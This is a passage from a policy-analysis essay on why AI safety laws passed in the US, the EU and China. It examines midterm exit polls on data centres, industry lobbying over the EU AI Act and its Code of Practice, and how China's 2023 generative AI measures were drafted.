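Scott Wiener's race for Nancy Pelosi's seat is an even weaker test of what voters thought about AI. The Anthropic-backed Public First network gave another $3 million in October to a super PAC supporting him, according to Hashim and Irwin. But San Franciscans had known Wiener for years, mainly for his housing laws, and could easily have voted for or against him for reasons unrelated to SB 53.

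Candidates' statements in the autumn are more informative. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI and described the technology as "the existential crisis of our time". Leading the Future, which had set out a year earlier to discourage politicians from regulating AI, spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

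### What voters meant in November

In the NBC exit poll for the November 3 midterms, 23 per cent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor, as Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Lau and colleagues say the question was about "AI and data centers" and write that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy.

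Because of the word "and" in the question, a voter who hated a substation planned near her home and one who feared human extinction could have given the same answer. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports a similar result, but the networks have long shared an exit poll, so it may not be independent confirmation. Voters can also call any number of issues a major factor. CBS News (2026) found that majorities of young voters, Latinos and women called the cost of living crucial, compared with the 23 per cent who said the same of data centres.

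Where voters could decide directly, they voted on data centres. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that 41 local measures to restrict data centres were on the ballot in ten states, and that the industry's side lost all but one. Democrats who campaigned partly on pausing construction won the governorships of Texas and Georgia. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made data centres central to his campaign and won a Senate seat two years after the cryptocurrency industry helped unseat him.

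Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stood for people's fear of losing their jobs, rising energy prices, and corruption by large technology companies. He did not credit the results to concern about AI safety, though he had a strong incentive to do so. Lori Lodes of Climate Power, an environmental group, said the issue had "defined affordability" for voters. Malloy, the Quinnipiac analyst, cited the environment, noise and energy use.

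Safety was also among the public's concerns about AI. When Navigator Research asked people for their two biggest concerns, 44 per cent chose safety and security, while 35 per cent chose the economy and 35 per cent the effect on society. But Navigator's safety option included scams as well as dangerous weapons and threats to humanity. In the AP poll, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing harm on their own. The state laws cover both dangers, but only when the harm is very large.

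CBS News also found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good tend to oppose data centres nearby. Data centres may give people who distrust AI in general something to vote against. If so, the November vote expressed a wish to restrain AI companies, though mostly through measures that would not make any model safer.

It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the Democrats' victory. CBS News called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump", citing voters' views of the economy, tariffs and the war with Iran, but Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that it looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. Gallup's October poll supports CBS's view, since voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war (Saad 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

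### The laws came first

| Date | Laws and proposals | How much AI mattered to voters |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act, three months after Newsom signed SB 53 | 7% put AI among their top five issues |
| April–May 2026 | Illinois legislature passes SB 315 | 6% of senior congressional staffers expect AI to be a top-three issue |
| July 2026 | Pritzker signs SB 315 | AI not among the issues that at least 4% of voters name unprompted |
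| August 2026 | OpenAI asks California to extend SB 53 | 11% put AI among their top five issues |
| September 2026 | California passes two laws on AI auditors; six companies sign the White House accord | 16% |
| October–November 2026 | Trahan rewrites the FRONTIER Act after the midterms | 21%; 56% of voters call AI and data centres crucial or a major factor |

Legislators wrote the three state safety laws in 2025 and the spring of 2026 and passed them all before the steep rise in AI's salience, so voters' anger that autumn cannot have produced them. The salience figures are national, and AI may have mattered more to Californians, who live near the industry. But it would have had to matter many times more to rank with housing or the cost of living.

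Legislators could have acted because they expected voters to become angry about AI later, as Wiener's regrets about social media suggest. Low salience at the time of a vote doesn't rule this out, but it means somebody had to persuade legislators that the anger was coming. The people who did so were mostly researchers, advocates and colleagues like Wiener.

Broad support probably did help the bills by making them safe to vote for. A legislator could back SB 315 without risking her voters' support, and would have gained none by opposing it. That would explain the lopsided votes even if no one's seat depended on them.

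The measures adopted after salience rose have not been especially strict, since neither California's SB 813 nor the White House accord binds developers. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act is the best candidate so far for a change that voters caused, because she dropped the limit on stricter state laws just over two weeks after the election. But the election also gave her party a majority in both chambers from January, so she had less need to keep the support of the Republicans who wanted that limit.

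## Do the explanations hold in Europe and China?

The American state laws share so much text, and apply to so nearly the same companies, that they are hardly separate tests of the three explanations. The European Union and China are better tests. EU citizens elect a parliament that can amend laws but not propose them, and Chinese citizens can't vote their government out. Yet China was the first to adopt binding AI rules, when it should have been among the last if such rules depended on politicians fearing the next election.

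### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, classified AI by use when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It wanted to ban a few uses, regulate risky ones such as hiring and policing, and leave most others alone. This approach suited software built for one task. But a general-purpose model has no particular use until somebody gives it one, so its developer had no duties under the proposal. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the Commission's expert group, had earlier proposed red lines for AI that people can no longer understand and control. His proposal failed, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels.

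Members of the European Parliament were already debating general-purpose AI in the summer of 2022, when few voters had heard of it. ChatGPT, which usually gets the credit for the change, was not released until November 30. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position within days of the release. That position would have applied some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose ones and left the Commission to work out the difficult details later. Large technology companies had already lobbied to put the duties on businesses that use a model instead of on its developer.

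Public alarm about ChatGPT therefore can't explain why the subject reached the agenda, though it may explain why Parliament pushed harder in 2023. Safety groups are a likelier cause. Leicht writes that they were mainly trying to get general-purpose models into the act. These groups included the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, a nonprofit which pointed out that developers were warning regulators about great dangers while racing to build more dangerous models.

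In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who were leading the bill through Parliament, proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would cover many harmless activities. In June Parliament settled on a narrower text. It would require developers of "foundation models" (models that others can adapt to many purposes) to show regulators the foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers whose models generated content would also have to summarise the copyrighted material used in training.

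European Digital Rights, a network of civil-liberties groups, thought this did too little. BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, also took part in the debate, while no general consumer association had registered support for SB 53. The AI Act gave consumer groups more to care about because it also covers matters such as credit scoring.

### What the large companies wanted

The large American companies wanted the EU to keep regulating uses of AI and not the models themselves. Microsoft made this argument to the Commission in March 2023, as OpenAI had shortly before it released ChatGPT. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would leave the EU if it could not comply with the act, though he later withdrew the threat. Around the time he made it, he was asking the US Senate for a licensing agency, but his company lobbied for flexibility in Brussels, where a strict law was a real prospect.

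Lobbying papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Swedish government show what the other companies asked for. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market. Google opposed a special tier for the most advanced models. Meta sent member states a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles. All of these requests would have reduced the companies' duties without hurting smaller competitors.

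The same investigation counted 97 meetings about AI between senior Commission officials and outsiders in 2023. Companies and trade associations had 84 of them (87 per cent), civil-society groups had 12, and academics had one. A later article by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) puts industry's share for the year at 78 per cent. In Parliament, industry had two-thirds of the 277 meetings that members registered. Parliament still voted for duties that the companies opposed, so having the most meetings was not enough to prevent this.

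### The French, German and Italian paper

By October 2023, negotiators from the EU's Parliament, Council and Commission were discussing a top tier of "very capable" models that independent auditors would check regularly. The Future Society estimated that about ten developers would fall into this tier. In November, Germany, France and Italy turned against the plan under pressure from domestic AI companies, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023).

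In a joint paper, France, Germany and Italy rejected statutory rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Developers would publish data sheets with each model's intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*. They would face no penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). A mandatory code without penalties is not effectively binding. Parliament's negotiators walked out of the talks.

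The paper was a serious threat because France, Germany and Italy needed only one more country to block a law in the Council. Blocking requires at least four governments that together represent more than 35 per cent of the EU's population, and these three represent almost half.

Two start-ups had unusually good access to these governments. Mistral had only 22 employees, but its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. In 2022, while still in office, he said that "we need more regulation". A year later he helped organise a letter in which 150 European companies warned that the act would damage Europe's competitiveness. Aleph Alpha, a German company, had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. It argued in its lobbying papers that the law should cover applications, not models, and the German government took up the argument.

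Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the start-ups "tipped the scales", but the French and German governments had their own reasons to listen to them. In April 2023, two months before that series of meetings began, an internal memo at Germany's economy ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because the subject was getting so much press. French and German politicians wanted a European rival to OpenAI, and Mistral and Aleph Alpha were the best candidates they had. Mistral, with 22 employees, could hardly have persuaded the French government if their interests had conflicted.

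In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. The investment made the talk of European independence less credible, but Mistral had enough reasons of its own to oppose the rules.

### The compromise

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. The deal placed some transparency duties on all developers of general-purpose models and reserved heavier duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. GPT-4 was the only model above that threshold at the time, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, called the final act "perfectly manageable for us".

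Corporate Europe Observatory describes this as capture. The act did drop much of Parliament's text, including most of the checks on fundamental rights. That gave the three governments a narrower law than Parliament wanted, but they had also asked for no statutory duties and no initial penalties, and the act includes both duties and penalties.

The result fits the moat theory even worse than the American laws do. The heaviest duties at first applied only to OpenAI's model and spared its small European competitors, rather than protecting OpenAI from them. A fixed threshold also covers more companies as training runs grow, so the exemption became less useful to those competitors each year.

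Parliament's approaching elections helped produce the deal. If the negotiators had not finished before the vote in June 2024, the whole act might have failed, including the parts about policing and hiring that many members cared about more. Safety groups had a similar problem. Leicht explains that they mainly wanted the part on general-purpose models, but joined a broad civil-society coalition at the last minute to save the entire bill. They needed allies with other concerns in Brussels, as they did in Sacramento.

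### The Code of Practice

The act left it to a Code of Practice to explain how developers should carry out their duties. Companies can choose to sign the Code and use it to show that they comply with the law, but those that refuse have to show this some other way.

*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code. Yoshua Bengio was among them. This gave experts more direct control than they had in California, where Newsom's working group could only recommend principles. But the companies had power too, because they could refuse to sign. One campaigner told Corporate Europe Observatory that without their signatures the Code would be "a joke", so the drafters had to offer the companies enough to persuade them to sign.

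Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, describes the drafting of the EU AI Code of Practice. Over a thousand people and organisations expressed interest, and the Commission's AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. Developers had their own workshops with the chairs. Everybody else attended large online meetings where they had to submit questions in advance and could react to speakers only with emojis. Civil-society groups got their own workshop after the third draft, when they heard that only minor changes were still possible. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* reports that American developers also had one-to-one meetings and exclusive access to the latest text.

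The companies thought the other side had the advantage. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, describes the working groups as led by members of civil society and their text as "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous".

Campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports on a complaint to the EU's ombudsman about the consultants' business ties to developers. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award while working on the Code. These ties are a fair reason for concern but explain little about the Code's text, since insiders said the consultants mostly organised meetings and summarised comments.

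The changes between the second draft, of December 2024, and the third, of March 2025, are better evidence of influence.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear risks, loss of human oversight | Developers must assess them | Developers must assess them |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Developers must assess it | Optional, unless foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced abilities |
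| Copyright in data from third parties | Carry out "due diligence" | Make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information |
| Output that infringes copyright | Prohibit such uses of the model | Make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk |

Google and Microsoft had asked in identical words for assessing discrimination risks to become optional, and the drafters agreed. The companies may have coordinated or copied from a trade association. Benifei and other members who had negotiated the act wrote to the Commission expressing "grave concern", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

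The cuts mainly affected rights and copyright. The final Code, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These are mostly the dangers that safety researchers had stressed since 2023. They may have stayed in the Code partly because Bengio and like-minded experts were in charge of the drafting, and partly because the largest developers already tested for most of them. A nonprofit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had also resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to" their resistance on copyright. The final Code still has five measures on copyright, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025).

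A day after the Code was published, Meta, Google and OpenAI had not decided whether to sign it, Agence Europe reported in *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*. Google and OpenAI signed within weeks, as did Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Meta refused, arguing that the Code went beyond the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which suggests that it found commitments on catastrophic risk easier to accept than those on copyright.

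### The digital omnibus

European companies wanted relief from regulation as much as American ones did. In the summer of 2025, dozens of start-ups asked the EU to pause enforcement of the AI Act. BeBeez reports that within days a coalition of 60 companies made a second appeal, whose signatories included Mistral's founders, Mercedes-Benz and Siemens Energy. The US government had already pressed for a pause in the spring. The Commission refused at the time, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

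In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months. The proposal was part of a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's data-protection and AI laws. The Commission left in place the duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August.

LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll back of digital rights* compares the proposals with what large technology companies had asked for. BEUC warned that the package would mainly benefit large companies at consumers' expense. Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026) calls the package an unprecedented rollback. Five of the big technology companies spent more than €35 million on EU lobbying in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. But the match between requests and proposals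 can't show whose requests influenced the outcome, because European manufacturers, start-ups and the US government wanted much the same thing.

The EU delayed its rules for ordinary business software but not those for the most powerful companies' models. If American lobbying had been the main cause, we would expect the opposite. Complaints from European industry explain the choice better than complaints from Google or Microsoft, because the high-risk rules would have affected thousands of European firms that had not yet prepared for them, while the largest developers were already following the Code.

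### How China's 2023 measures took shape

Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, traced the terms in China's finished AI rules back through state newspapers, academic work and company publications. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), he found that scholars, journalists, companies and mid-level officials supplied much of the detail. He also found that Xi Jinping sets broad priorities but does not seem to have managed the AI rules, although outsiders often assume that Xi decides Chinese technology policy himself.

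The main drafter was the Cyberspace Administration of China, the agency that polices the internet. It knows more about censorship than about machine learning, so it consults widely. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, reports that officials may speak to more than a hundred experts about one regulation and ask some of them to draft parts of it.

Two rules that came before the 2023 measures show how outsiders could influence the text. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* reported that delivery riders were running red lights, and dying, because algorithms gave them too little time. Sociologists had studied these riders for years, but few people noticed until the article went viral. Within a year the agency had added protections for such workers to its draft rules on recommendation algorithms, and advisers told Sheehan that the article was the reason. Public anger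 therefore changed a law in a country without competitive elections. Meanwhile, the police detained riders who organised strikes, so the government responded to the anger while suppressing the people best able to sustain it.

Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, influenced the other rule by changing its vocabulary. Regulators were worried about "deepfakes", but in 2020 Tencent's research institute proposed the more neutral term "deep synthesis", and the agency adopted it. This may have backfired, because the new term covered far more of Tencent's products than the old one, including AI-written text.

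The agency completed the deep synthesis rule five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It soon decided that the rule, which was designed for faked videos, was inadequate for chatbots, and it published a new draft rule in April 2023.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is authentic, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take "effective measures to improve" its quality |
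| Who is covered | Services for "the public", undefined | Research and internal use exempt |
| Illegal output | Stop the model from producing it again within three months | Stop it, remove it and report it |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No ban |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None of their own |
| Political content | Must embody "core socialist values" | The same, and the duty extends to users |
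| Issued by | The Cyberspace Administration | The Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies |

Most of this comparison comes from Sun and Zeng's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. They think comments from legal experts, state research institutes and companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime probably led to several of the changes to the draft. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the objections from China's AI policy community as unprecedented. Scholars held round tables and published specific amendments. Baidu, which had released its chatbot to invited users a month before the draft, lobbied quietly for similar ones. Zhang Linghan, a leading legal scholar, summed up the new mood with a Communist Party phrase: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

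Other parts of the government wanted changes too. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, signed the final measures second, ahead of five other agencies, and in the Chinese system the order of signatures is a sign of influence. The measures also gained three articles that encourage innovation and came out a day after the premier publicly encouraged the large technology companies, according to Jia and Wang (2023).

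These influences are hard to separate because they all favoured a softer draft. The economy had grown by only 3.1 per cent in 2022, more than a fifth of young people in the job market were out of work by June 2023, and ChatGPT had shown that Chinese companies were behind. The government might have softened the draft for these reasons even if it had never heard from Baidu.

Events a few years earlier suggest that the economy mattered more than the lobbying. Between 2020 and 2022 China's technology companies were rich and well connected, yet they could not stop a crackdown that included a $2.8 billion fine for Alibaba. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the party tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels weak. This pattern is plausible but not well tested, because there have been only a few such periods and their boundaries were drawn in hindsight. It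 does, however, explain why officials listened to companies in 2023 when they had not in 2021.

### Regulation in the state's own interest

Scholars, companies and economic planners won changes to the duties that made chatbots hard to build, but a chatbot still may not produce text that undermines the party. Sheehan calls control of information the overriding goal of Chinese AI regulation. Since 1949 the party had chosen which news stories people saw, and it began to attack recommendation algorithms in 2016 and 2017 because a popular news app was using software to make that choice.

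The Chinese state regulated chatbots to protect its own power, a motive that none of the three explanations covers well. The public did not ask the state to censor chatbots, the companies would rather have avoided the expense, and the experts helped with the wording but did not set the goal. The self-interested officials in Law and Libecap's study come closest, but a bureau's desire for a larger budget is a much smaller motive than a ruling party's desire to stay in power. The Cyberspace Administration had both motives. It spent years establishing itself as the regulator for algorithms, and each new rule added to its authority.

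Sheehan warns against explaining the rules only by the government's desire for control. Many of the people who shaped them worried about fraud, privacy and working conditions, as their counterparts abroad did, and some of their proposals became law. Such proposals could succeed as long as they did not challenge the main purpose of control.

European governments also acted in the state's interest, though for different ends. They sought wide exemptions from the AI Act for police and national security, and the act left out military AI from the start. France and Germany defended their national AI companies partly for the sake of economic power. But in Europe, Parliament, the courts and campaigners could oppose the governments in public.

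In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) find that Chinese rules still mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes, though official concern about catastrophe has grown since 2023. In September 2024 prominent Chinese scientists joined foreign colleagues in calling for emergency preparedness. The same month, a government standards committee published a non-binding framework that covered weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, and in April 2025 Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems. Chinese experts seem to have helped put catastrophic risk on the agenda without yet obtaining a law to address it.

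### Agenda, timing, content and survival

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Legislators and safety groups took up general-purpose models before ChatGPT | The state already wanted control of online content; ChatGPT drew its attention to chatbots |
| Timing | ChatGPT, then the deadline of the 2024 elections | ChatGPT, then a weak economy |
| Content | Governments narrowed Parliament's text; companies weakened the Code on copyright and discrimination | Scholars, companies and economic planners eased the technical duties; political control stayed |
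| Survival | Duties for general-purpose models remain; the Commission sought to delay those for high-risk uses | The measures remain, and more rules have followed |

ChatGPT influenced the timing of regulation in both Europe and China, although it was not a deadly disaster of the kind that usually produces safety laws. It influenced officials mainly by showing them what the technology could do and, in China, that their country was behind. In Wilson's account, policy entrepreneurs need a scandal, but here an impressive product was nearly as effective.

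Companies' influence depended on what governments wanted from them. Mistral and Baidu obtained concessions when their governments were anxious about falling behind the United States. Governor Newsom had an AI industry to keep in California, whereas Illinois had little of that industry for Governor Pritzker to lose. Spending alone does not explain companies' influence, since Mistral was tiny and Google spent far more but obtained less.

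The similarity of the safety provisions is harder to explain by national politics. The European Code and the American laws call for much the same kind of safety framework from developers. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI has the same structure, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Voters in three political systems did not think of this independently, and Zhang and colleagues note that leading AI companies already widely used such policies. Since company researchers and outside experts had worked on these ideas together, the spread of the model fits both the industry and the expertise explanations.

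Whether rules survive may depend on a government's other goals. In 2026 President Trump cancelled the first version of an order on AI because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) replied that China had the world's most burdensome AI rules for four years and largely caught up in that time. China's experience is good evidence that regulation need not stop an industry from growing. It is weaker evidence about the effect of strict safety rules, because China's rules dealt mostly with content and its government relaxed them when they threatened to hold its companies back.
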